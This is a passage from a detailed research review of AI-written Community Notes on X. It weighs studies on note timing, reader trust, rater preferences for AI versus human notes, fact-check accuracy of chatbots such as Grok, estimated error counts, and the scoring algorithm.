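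The result also depends on how quickly a post's views tail off. Research cited in the roll-out study found that an ordinary post gets half its views in about 80 minutes. If views kept tailing off at that rate, the earlier note would mean about 350,000 fewer views without a correction.

On the first curve, saving an hour matters much more early than late. Publishing a note two hours after the post instead of three prevents about 80,000 uncorrected views, while publishing it after eleven hours instead of twelve prevents about 22,000. AI could therefore publish the first note on most posts and still do little good if its notes usually appear half a day after the post.

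### Explanations and trust

In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) tested whether readers trust particular corrections. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 real posts each, half of them misleading. A control group saw the posts alone. For the others, each misleading post came with a flag from expert fact-checkers without an explanation, the same kind of flag from community fact-checkers, or a real Community Note explaining what was wrong.

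On a scale of 0 to 100, people's trust averaged 59 for expert flags, 57 for community flags and 63 for notes. After adjusting for differences between people and posts, trust was 4.8 points higher for notes than for expert flags. Since community flags without an explanation scored slightly lower than expert flags, the gain seems to come from the explanation and not from who gave it. Supporters of both Trump and Biden trusted notes more than flags, but people who said they rarely relied on fact-checks showed no significant gain.

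Notes were also better at warning people about misleading posts, raising their ratings of how misleading those posts were by 9.6 points, compared with 7.1 for expert flags. Discernment still improved by about the same amount, 6.4 points with notes and 6.1 with flags. Flags helped more with accurate posts, because people who saw some posts flagged became more confident in the rest. That inference was safe in the experiment, where every misleading post had a flag or a note. On X, where most misleading posts have neither, it could lead people to believe false posts.

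The experiment used only notes that raters on X had already approved, on posts that really were misleading. It shows that people trust good explanations more than bare flags, but it didn't test whether they would trust bad explanations less, which calibrated trust requires.

### Do the gains carry over to AI-written notes?

People wrote all the notes in the Drolsbach experiment, which appeared in May 2024, more than a year before X admitted its first AI note writer. The studies of sharing also use data from before AI began writing notes. No study from 2026 appears to have measured how AI-written notes affect the spread of posts. Miller and colleagues measure how many notes AI writes, how quickly it writes them and how many people see them, while *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* is about the notes' quality and helpfulness.

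It is reasonable to guess that an AI-written note has about the same effect as a human-written one, since most readers won't see the label that marks it as AI-written. AI notes might even do slightly better if they are written plainly. In Slaughter's data, notes that a fifth-grader could read were associated with a 47.4% reduction in later reposts, compared with 38.8% for notes above a tenth-grade level, though the plainer writing may not have caused the difference.

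The bigger uncertainty is which posts the extra notes go on. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes on popular posts prevented the most reposts, while posts with few reposts often gained slightly after a note. If AI writers move on to obscure or old posts, each new note will do less good than the average note in these studies, and some may bring new readers to a forgotten falsehood. This doesn't seem to be happening with the Community Writer yet, given how many views its notes get.

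## Do the people who rate notes prefer those written by AI?

Raters on X prefer AI-written notes, but by less than overall approval rates suggest. Across the platform, they approve AI notes about twice as often as human ones, but when both are on the same post, most raters score them equally. Although X displays the human notes more often, the display rates are about equal after adjusting for the AI notes arriving later and getting fewer ratings. Much of the overall gap in approval seems to come from which posts AI accounts write on.

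### A field test with ordinary raters

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. Community Notes raters judged the notes as part of their usual rating, whereas earlier studies had relied on benchmarks, experts or paid participants, who may give the answers they think the researchers want. The bot published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets of notes 108,169 ratings.

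When X offered the bot a post, Grok searched the web and X for evidence. It also reported who the author was and how commenters had taken the post, to help the bot recognise jokes. The instructions specified sources from the left, centre and right. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then classified 29.0% of posts as needing no note and another 6.9% as having too little evidence. For the rest, it used Grok's evidence to write a note of under 280 characters. The bot checked the links and the length, and ran the draft through X's model for predicting whether people will find a note helpful. It did not look at notes others had already proposed.

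Li and Bakker scored each rating 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. A plain average would be misleading, because some raters are more generous than others and some notes draw far more ratings. Li and Bakker therefore used a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each rater and each note its own baseline and then estimates how much AI authorship adds to the score. That amount can vary with the rater's politics, which X infers from past ratings and places on a scale from negative (left-leaning) to positive (right-leaning).

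For a rater at the centre of the scale, the model predicts an average score of about 0.79 for a human note and 0.89 for an AI note, an advantage of 10 points out of 100. The advantage shrinks towards both extremes, and faster on the right. The published coefficients imply that it is still 10 points at −0.5 but only 1 point at +0.5, and that it disappears just beyond that.

The paper describes AI notes as doing better across the political spectrum, and the simple averages support this. On average, 73% of right-leaning raters' ratings of an AI note were "helpful", compared with 67% for a note written by a person. But a second version of the model, which sorts raters into three groups, estimates the advantage at nearly 10 points among neutral and left-leaning raters and about 1 point among right-leaning ones. Bridging favors notes that both sides support, so the small advantage on the right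 probably means AI notes benefit less than the 10-point figure suggests.

Another comparison used only people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 21,978 such pairs of ratings, the rater gave both notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. Among raters who had a preference, 54% preferred the AI note, a slim majority but too consistent to be chance.

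The advantage also depends on the topic. It was largest on health and medicine, at 17 points, and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, at about 14. It was 11 points on politics and elections, 6.5 on science and technology, and 3 on AI-generated content, but the last two figures are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The health estimate is also uncertain, since it fell to 12 points on posts that had both kinds of note, with a margin of error that included zero.

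Li and Bakker think the bot did best where authoritative sources are plentiful. It had no reverse image search and no tool for detecting AI-generated pictures, which would explain its weak result on AI-generated content. Purnell is more optimistic about this topic. AI accounts label 39.4% of the posts they write on as manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for people, and Purnell attributes the difference to a natural advantage in detecting altered images. But frequent use of the label doesn't show that it is used correctly, and Li and Bakker's raters saw little or no advantage. When the bot skipped a post about AI-generated content for lack of evidence, people went on to write a note on it 73% of the time.

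### Late notes and missing ratings

X displayed 13.07% of the bot's notes and 18.02% of the human notes on the same posts, which seems to contradict the ratings. Li and Bakker argue that the comparison is unfair to the bot because its notes came later. During the study, X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, people wrote 66.0% of their notes before the bot wrote its own.

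Notes posted later get less exposure and so fewer ratings. The median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51. X's algorithm pulls every note's score towards zero, and overcoming that pull takes many ratings, so a note with a few enthusiastic ratings can score below one with many lukewarm ones.

Li and Bakker tried several ways of removing the effect of timing:

| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | AI notes rejected | Human notes rejected |
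|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes in the study | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| Notes rescored using only raters who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The human lead in display is statistically significant only in the first row. In the others, AI and human notes are about level.

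The last row is the paper's main test. Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then reran X's scoring algorithm on those ratings. AI notes now had a higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 against 0.18. After adjusting for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is statistically significant but small, since a note needs about 0.40 to be displayed. So few ratings per note remained that only 30 to 40 of the 1,674 notes would have been displayed, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in display rates.

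Another of Li and Bakker's checks is less favourable to the bot. They paired each AI note with each human note on the same post and compared the scores X had given them. With every post weighted equally, the AI note won 46.4% of the time (confidence interval 42.8% to 50.1%). Those scores still include the effect of timing, so the result is compatible with equal quality, but it does not suggest that raters strongly favour AI.

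Raters rejected AI notes less often than human notes in every row, although the gap in the last row could be chance. This difference is more consistent than the one in display rates. The bot's notes were no more likely than people's to win enough agreement for display, but raters actively disliked a smaller share of them.

### Why the platform-wide gap is larger

Over Purnell's seven months of data, X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Purnell's "verdict success rate", which is displayed notes as a share of all notes either displayed or rejected, was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes.

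The measure leaves out undecided notes, which make up 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes. It also leaves out some notes too recent to have a status, so it covers only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes. Purnell's reason for excluding undecided notes is that a note few people have rated has not failed. But some notes have plenty of ratings and remain undecided because only one political side likes them. The aim of bridging is to win over both sides, so leaving those notes out makes any writer look better.

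Purnell uses the rate to project that X would display 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings if more people rated them. The projection assumes that the notes raters skipped are as good as those they rated. That may be too generous, because raters may have skipped many of them as dull or unnecessary.

Withdrawing bad notes can also raise the display rate. Miller and colleagues explain that by June 2026 the Community Writer was checking ratings every minute and deleting notes that seemed unlikely to be displayed, sometimes after only three ratings. Many of these notes disappeared before raters could reject them. Miller and colleagues' own comparison is fairer because it counts deletions as well as rejections as low-quality outcomes. They still find that, among notes with enough ratings to judge, the Community Writer had the highest display rate of the groups they compared.

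The choice of posts probably matters most. AI accounts choose from posts that X users have already flagged in some way, while people write about whatever they like, including obscure posts that few raters will see. AI accounts can also submit only notes saying that a post is misleading. About 17.6% of human notes say the post is *not* misleading, and if X displayed none of those, the display rate for the remaining human notes would be 10.9%, compared with 8.9% for all human notes.

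Human notes do much better on the kinds of posts that AI accounts get to work on. In Li and Bakker's study, X displayed 18.0% of human notes on posts that their bot had chosen, the same rate as for AI notes in Purnell's data and twice the rate for human notes generally. Their bot's rate of 13.07% was higher than that of 84.7% of human writers across the platform, but lower than the rate for people writing on the same posts. The match at 18.0% is partly luck, because the two studies cover different bots and slightly different months, and Li and Bakker's covers only English-language posts.

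The Community Writer is the most selective about which posts it writes notes for. Before it drafts anything, a model predicts whether a post will get a displayed note, based on the post's text, its engagement and its author's history with Community Notes. In June 2026, only 17.1% of posts in the largest feed passed this filter. Choosing posts well takes skill and spares volunteers from rating notes that are unlikely to be displayed. But a high display rate achieved this way is weak evidence that raters prefer the AI's writing.

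Selection may also explain part of the gap Purnell found on politics, where X displayed 15.8% of AI notes and only 5.7% of human ones. Purnell concludes that AI could get corrections displayed on contested subjects where volunteers usually fail to agree. Li and Bakker's results give this some support, because the 11-point advantage they found for AI notes on political posts fell only to 9.5 points on posts that had both kinds of note.

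Not all AI accounts do well. In Purnell's data, the seven busiest all had verdict success rates above 86%, but two small ones had rates of 31.6% and 46.2%, well below the human average.

### What raters object to

Raters who mark a note as unhelpful can tick reasons. In Purnell's data, the most common reason for AI notes was "note not needed", which accompanied 50.6% of unhelpful ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Purnell gives examples of notes that were accurate but missed the point. One correctly identified the origin of a meme character, although the post was a joke. Another pointed out that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about the discussion there. A third carefully sourced a clip that was obviously entertainment.

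These percentages make the problem look more peculiar to AI than it is, because raters marked AI notes as unhelpful less often to begin with (31.8% of ratings, against 35.3%). Multiplying the two figures gives each complaint as a share of all ratings:

| Reason given | AI notes, share of unhelpful ratings | Human notes, share of unhelpful ratings | AI notes, share of all ratings | Human notes, share of all ratings |
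|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note not needed | 50.6% | 42.4% | 16% | 15% |
| Missing key points | 46.3% | 49.3% | 15% | 17% |
| Incorrect | 31.9% | 31.6% | 10% | 11% |
| Opinion or speculation | 28.4% | 39.2% | 9% | 14% |
| Argumentative or biased | 21.2% | 33.3% | 7% | 12% |

The clearest difference is in tone, since raters found AI notes much less opinionated and argumentative than human ones. They called AI notes incorrect nearly as often as human notes, and unnecessary only slightly more often.

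Li and Bakker found much the same on matched posts. Raters who gave a favourable rating were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and unbiased language (48.3% against 45.5%). Raters who gave an unfavourable rating were equally likely to call either kind incorrect. Li and Bakker also checked the cited websites against Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources, and found that AI notes cited somewhat more credible sites. That check covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links, partly because the service doesn't rate social media posts.

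"Note not needed" stood out more in their study, at 36.6% for AI notes and 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. The gap is odd because if a post needs no correction, both notes should be unnecessary. Li and Bakker found that the complaint often arose when the bot took a joke, satire or an opinion literally. People had also usually written their notes first, so some raters may have meant that another note already covered the point.

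The bot also missed posts that needed a note. Of those it skipped as not needing one, 7.8% later got a human-written note that X displayed. Stricter filtering would reduce the complaints but would probably make the bot miss more such posts.

### Can people improve an AI's draft?

Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft and contributors suggest changes, might solve the problem of judgement by involving people earlier. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, a University of Washington study, examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026, covering 10,600 posts. The researchers used a language model to sort 10,458 suggestions by purpose, after checking its labels against their own.

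About 40% of the suggestions were disputes over factual claims, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% were requests for more context. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised sources and 31.3% of editorial ones, but only 1.2% of those that expressed personal values. Nearly half of all suggestions had neither a link nor a checkable claim.

Raters scored the final versions significantly higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. The researchers analysed 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion to see which kinds helped. Suggestions that challenged the main claim were associated with a rise of 0.085 in the helpfulness score, and formatting edits with a rise of 0.081. Both are several times the 0.019 gap between AI and human notes that Li and Bakker found, though the two studies calculate scores slightly differently.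 Criticism of sources, which Grok adopted most readily, had no clear effect. Suggestions from ideologically extreme raters were associated with smaller gains.

Human suggestions probably improve AI drafts, but we can't tell from the study how much. It has no comparison group of drafts that Grok revised without suggestions, and Grok also reconsiders whether the story has changed each time it rewrites a note. Weak drafts gained the most, which would also happen if some of them had received low first ratings by chance.

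Better drafts have not yet led to many displayed notes. X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters, about half the number needed for display, so at least half of these notes had no realistic chance of being displayed. Collaborative notes may also be written on harder or less interesting posts, since 76.5% of the posts had no other note.

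### Helpfulness, accuracy and trust

Raters are volunteers, and the most active ones differ from ordinary readers. In the Washington study, people who rated collaborative notes had given an average of 936 ratings each and held more polarised political positions than other raters.

Raters also see the label that marks a note as AI-written. About 5% of suggestions on collaborative notes objected to the use of AI, even though they came from people willing to take part in an AI-assisted process. Such objections may lower AI notes' ratings, so the scores may understate how much raters like the text. But the label could also raise ratings if some raters assume that a machine has no political side. None of these studies hid or varied the label, so their results don't show how much it affects ratings.

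The ratings also measure perceived helpfulness, which is narrower than accuracy. DiResta describes the rule as requiring a diverse set of raters to agree that a note is "fair and accurate", but on the form they judge whether it is helpful. Raters may find a note more helpful because it sounds calmer, even if its facts are the same. The Community Writer is built to win their approval. X trained one of its two writing models on what people had found helpful before, and one of its filters compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. One step, however, examines the evidence directly by comparing screenshots of a post's pictures or video with screenshots of the pages the note cites.

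Helpfulness ratings may not predict how a note affects readers. Raters preferred Li and Bakker's AI notes to the human ones, even though the AI notes were longer and harder to read, at about a tenth-grade level compared with a seventh-grade level. But in Slaughter and colleagues' data on sharing, the plainest notes were associated with the largest drops in reposts.

Ratings are even less direct evidence of public trust. People scrolling past a displayed note rarely see competing notes or have time to open the links, as raters often do. Keith Coleman told Indicator that the growing number of displayed AI notes is proof that people value them, but that number depends on what raters approve, not on what readers believe. Purnell's dataset contains 35.5 million ratings but doesn't record whether people who only read a note believed it.

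## Are AI-written fact-checks correct?

AI fact-checks are usually right about claims that somebody has already investigated. They are wrong more often about breaking news, pictures and video, and facts that changed recently. Researchers have tested chatbot verdicts fairly thoroughly, but nobody seems to have published an independent audit of the AI-written notes that X displays. Any estimate of how many of those notes are wrong therefore has to assume an error rate.

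### When fact-checkers disagree

Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared AI verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers in their study of requests to Grok and Perplexity on X. In the version that Rand circulated in February 2026, professionals rated 100 posts. Grok's replies matched a fact-checker's rating 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, but the fact-checkers matched each other only 64.0% of the time. Even a flawless checker would score badly on this test, because no verdict can match both professionals when they rate a post differently.

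The team's September 2026 version, which Wack and Warren summarise, uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4, partly because Grok's score rose by 3.4 points but more because the fact-checkers' agreement with each other fell by 4.7 points on the new set of posts. With a sample of only 100 posts, chance alone can move a percentage by several points. The two versions may also not have tested quite the same system, since Grok did better through its programming interface than in its public replies in the earlier one.

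Grok-3 agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, but that doesn't mean it is as accurate as they are. Two fact-checkers may know the same facts and differ over whether a slanted post is "false" or "partly true", while Grok could differ from them because it got a date wrong. Both kinds of disagreement lower the agreement rate equally.

Grok and Perplexity also often disagree with each other. On posts that both had rated, they gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. If those posts were clearly true or false, one bot was wrong each time, so the two bots must have mistaken true for false, or false for true, on an average of at least 6.8% of the posts they both rated.

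Wack and Warren found much more agreement when they ran a similar check on Grok's answers from early 2026. Perplexity's search model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But these percentages exclude most of the hard cases, because they leave out posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve and posts to which Grok had given a mixed answer. Classifying Grok's replies also takes some judgment. Two people who sorted the same 100 replies into true, false, mixed or declined agreed on only 84.

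AI fact-checks can also be compared with displayed Community Notes. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports from the early version of the Renault study that the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Some of these ratings will be mistakes, but a post can be literally true and still mislead. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of displayed notes on posts Grok had judged true dealt with framing, missing context, outdated information or side details and didn't dispute the main claim.

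Niwa, Yamada and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) that any accuracy score depends on which claims the testers check, the date as of which the claims are judged, and which sources count as evidence. They fixed all three in advance. They took 85 questions about rumours that circulated on Japanese social media, collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators then checked every claim against a preselected list of websites.

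The annotators couldn't settle 29% of the claims, although they had about nine web pages to consult for each. Of the claims they could settle, 21% were wrong. One wrong answer was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, when it is free. Almost half of the questions had answers that can change over time, so a chatbot's correct verdict can be wrong by the time someone finds it in a thread six months later.

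### Claims with known verdicts

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. The models chose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answered that they lacked enough information. The team scored them with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts all six labels equally, so a model can't score well by getting only the common ones right.

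Standard models answering from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot, raising GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

The team then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the six that best matched the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best went from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The researchers conclude that the models' main weakness is finding the right information, not reasoning about it. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six 98% of the time. A model given the right summary needs little reasoning, because it only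 has to recognise the matching article and copy the verdict.

Web search also supplied some of the existing fact-checks, and GPT-4o with search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can find and repeat an existing fact-check, which is useful because so many rumours come back. It did not separately test claims that nobody had checked yet, so it is weak evidence about those. The models are also old, from 2024 and early 2025.

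In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on material much closer to what circulates on X. They took notes on politics and finance, in five languages, that X displayed in 2025 and used a language model to turn them into 15,992 short claims, each labelled true or false according to the note. They tested ten models on the 3,578 most recent claims without showing the models the posts or notes. The scores are again macro F1, here out of 100. With only two labels, they are roughly comparable to the percentage of claims a model gets right.

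| Model | Working from memory | With extended reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |

Search helped every model that had access to it, and it helped more than reasoning did. Grok 4.3 scored best in every language and topic, but its scores ranged from 77.0 on French finance to 92.5 on Japanese finance. Giving it the links that the human note writers had cited added only 2 points, so it was probably already finding most of what it needed.

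This test is too easy in some ways. The claims date from 2025 and the tests took place in 2026, so a search could turn up later news reports, fact-checks or perhaps the notes themselves. Singh and colleagues also dropped any claim that depended on a picture or video. The test is too hard in another way, because their audit found that the labels matched an independent judgment only 90.3% of the time. A perfect checker would have been marked wrong wherever a label was wrong, so Grok's true error rate on these claims was probably below 16%.

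Newer models aren't always more faithful to their sources. The company Vectara runs a public leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarize a document. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did this in 6.5% to 19.2% of summaries. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did it in 5.6%. Gemini 4 Argon did it in 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. An unsupported claim can still be true, and a 280-character note has less room for such claims than a summary does. But a fact-check that cites a page for something the page doesn't contain misleads anyone who relies on the link.

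Chatbots have had mixed results when tested on ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers were mostly accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. But the chatbots sometimes presented old figures as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

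Chatbots did worse on fake images and newly invented stories. In August, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation about fake content circulating online, both before and after the charity published its own articles about it. So a chatbot may not find or use a fact-check even when one is available on the web.

### How the errors happen

The false note that dated MSNBC's "No Kings" clip to 2017 cited working links that didn't support the date, and X's admission tests wouldn't catch that kind of error. The bot's account later posted a correction with a screenshot of the mistake, according to CJR.

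The Community Writer's screenshot comparison is stricter. According to Miller and colleagues, if a note claims that footage comes from somewhere else, the cited page must contain exactly the same footage. That rule would probably have stopped the Boston note, because a page about a 2017 march can't contain a clip first broadcast in 2025. But X doesn't require other AI writers to run such a check, and the model that compares the screenshots can also make mistakes.

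Some errors come from outdated training data. CJR found a note that cited ABC News and dated an incident with immigration agents to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Another note called Trump a private citizen. The models probably took the current events from recent reports and the background from training data that ended before the 2024 election. Raters voted both notes down, which was easy because most people know who the president is. If a bot named the wrong person as head of a county health department, few raters would notice.

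Other errors, and many gaps, occur because the bot can't reach the evidence. DiResta found that claims about polling hours or identification rules are fairly easy to check unless official websites block her bot. The bot also couldn't read officials' posts on X unless she paid for access. During the 2020 election, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, used its contacts with election officials to answer viral allegations quickly on its Rumor Control page. A similar page that bots could read would help a note writer more than a better model would.

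The hardest cases are rumours about a supposedly recent event, such as one based on a video of a ballot worker doing something odd. DiResta points out that these rumours are powerful because they sometimes turn out to be true. Until somebody finds out what happened, the sensible response is to wait, as the Community Writer does when it lacks good sources.

In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok replied in a median of 59 seconds. It gave a true or false verdict on 78% of the posts it answered about, gave a mixed verdict on 20%, and declined on 2.1%. When one of these posts got a displayed note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Grok's answer may therefore be the only one available for most of the time that people are arguing about a post.

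The results are worst in wartime. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found Grok inconsistent at recognising AI-generated footage and at telling whether an account belonged to the Iranian government. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, including replies during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, and found that Grok was still uneven. It sometimes missed manipulated material and at other times answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers. This sample probably overstates Grok's accuracy, because Factnameh's work had already come up in those conversations.

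Cameron Martel, an assistant professor of marketing at Johns Hopkins who studies warning labels, told Glauser that language models have no existing information about what is happening now. Web search partly solves this, but only once someone has published a reliable account. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* suggests that Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong across many posts and may improve over time, but strongly advises against trusting any single verdict on fast-moving news or images of conflict. This fits the evidence but is awkward for users, because someone who types "is this true?" wants to know about a single post.

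### Has anyone audited the notes X displays?

People usually quote an accuracy figure of 97% for Community Notes. Miller and colleagues take it from a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Laprevotte gives the figure as 98% and adds that medical professionals judged the notes. Allen's study appeared more than a year before X accepted an AI note writer, and it covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources, so it doesn't show how accurate AI notes are on elections, wars or celebrity rumours.

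X's own paper on the Community Writer doesn't show whether the tool's notes are correct, because it measures quality by rater approval. A false note that raters liked would count as a success.

The closest thing to a recent audit is the one Singh and colleagues ran on their labels, which matched independent judgments 90.3% of the time. Probably fewer than a tenth of displayed notes are wrong, because some mismatches don't reflect an error in the note. In some cases, the language model sharpened a claim when it extracted it from the post. Others involved disputed questions, such as the status of Kashmir, where the note's position and the independent judge's were both reasonable. In a third group, the note addressed the surrounding context instead of the exact claim. The audit didn't separate AI notes from human ones, and AI accounts wrote only a small share of the notes displayed in 2025.

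Wack and Warren's data allow another rough check. In their sample, X had displayed notes on about 800 posts that Grok had judged true or false. On about 100 of these (12%), the note disputed the main claim of a post Grok had judged true, so either Grok or the note was wrong. Grok's errors alone could explain that number. Perplexity disagreed with about 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts. If Grok was wrong in all those cases, and X displayed notes on those posts at the same 7% rate as on posts Grok judged false, there would be about 108 conflicts. The data are therefore compatible with displayed notes being nearly always right, but don't prove it. They also again combine notes by people and AI.

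A proper audit need not be expensive. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 to check each claim from scratch. At that price, checking 1,000 displayed AI notes with two claims each would cost about $15,000.

### How many wrong notes a day?

Purnell's figures imply that about 200 notes a day were displayed between September 2025 and March 2026, about 28 of them written by AI accounts. By June 2026, notes from the Community Writer alone appeared on about 130 posts a day. Until someone audits these notes, we can only estimate the number of errors by multiplying these counts by a range of assumed error rates. The 3% row corresponds to Allen's result for vaccine notes, and the 10% row to a pessimistic reading of the audit by Singh and colleagues.

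| Assumed share of notes that are wrong | All displayed notes, September 2025 to March 2026 (200 a day) | AI notes in the same period (28 a day) | Community Writer, June 2026 (130 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 6 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 10 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 20 | 2.8 | 13 |

Even in the worst row, X would show 13 wrong notes a day from the Community Writer and 117 correct ones. The wrong ones could still do damage if they appeared on widely seen posts, but 13 a day is small for a platform of X's size.

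The number of false posts that go uncorrected is much larger. In Wack and Warren's sample from January and February 2026, Grok judged about 9,250 posts false, and only 7.0% of them had a displayed note, which leaves about 146 a day without one. Perplexity agreed with only 79.8% of Grok's "false" verdicts, so if we assume Grok was wrong about a fifth of these posts, about 116 a day remain. Since this is a 10% sample, the full total could be up to 1,160 a day, though it is probably somewhat less because posts that many people asked about were likely to be in the sample already. Posts that nobody asked Grok about would add more. Not all of these posts needed a note, since some will have had hardly any readers.

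A wrong note may do more harm than a right one does good, because it can lead readers to disbelieve a true post and appears to be endorsed by people who usually disagree. Counting right and wrong notes therefore isn't enough to decide whether more notes are worth the errors. If a wrong note does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, and a share *e* of notes is wrong, the net benefit per note is (1 − *e*) − *ke*, which is positive when *e* is below 1/(1 + *k*). At a 3% error rate, extra notes help overall unless a wrong one does more than 32 times as much harm as a right one does good. At 10%, the limit is 9 times.

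The error rate that matters here is that of the extra notes, which could be higher than the average. Notes on old, well-documented rumours are the easiest to get right. As AI writers take on newer claims, claims about video and claims in languages with fewer sources, their error rate could rise even if the models don't get worse.

Displayed notes are only part of the total, and drafts can spread by screenshot, as the Boston note did. The Community Writer proposes notes on about 1,400 posts a day. If 10% were wrong, it would propose about 140 wrong notes a day, although its quick deletions leave less time for someone to copy them.

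There are probably far more wrong chatbot answers than wrong notes. Wack and Warren's sample implies that Grok gets about 6,000 genuine requests a day containing one of the sample's four phrases. If 10% to 20% of the answers were wrong, which fits the benchmark results for Grok 4.3, Grok would give 600 to 1,200 wrong answers a day. Even at the low end, that would be more than 40 wrong Grok answers for each wrong note by the Community Writer, though most of the answers have very few readers.

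## Can volunteer raters keep up with the volume?

Volunteers on X give enough ratings in total to judge every note that people and AI propose, but the ratings are spread very unevenly. More than half of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, too few for X to display them. To manage the load, X limits how many notes each AI writer can propose, based on how raters received its earlier ones. The limits reduce the number of ratings needed, but they do little for corrections on polarised subjects, which often remain undecided because only one side likes them.

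### How a note gets its score

Raters mark a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's main scoring model then tries to predict each rating:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings, and the rater intercept is how generous a rater tends to be. The rater factor places the rater on a scale that in practice runs from left to right, and the note factor measures how far a note appeals to one end of it. The note intercept is the approval left over after the other terms are accounted for, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score. If a right-leaning rater likes a note that appeals to the right, the two factors already predict that, so the rating adds little to the score.

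X refits the model every hour, choosing the values that minimize prediction error plus a penalty on large values. According to Laprevotte, the penalty is 0.15 on squared intercepts and 0.03 on squared factors. Because the intercept penalty is five times heavier, the model attributes approval to political viewpoint wherever possible. The main model displays a note only if its score is at least 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5.

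The intercept penalty also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. For a note with *k* ratings, the score is the average leftover approval multiplied by *k*/(*k* + 8.97).

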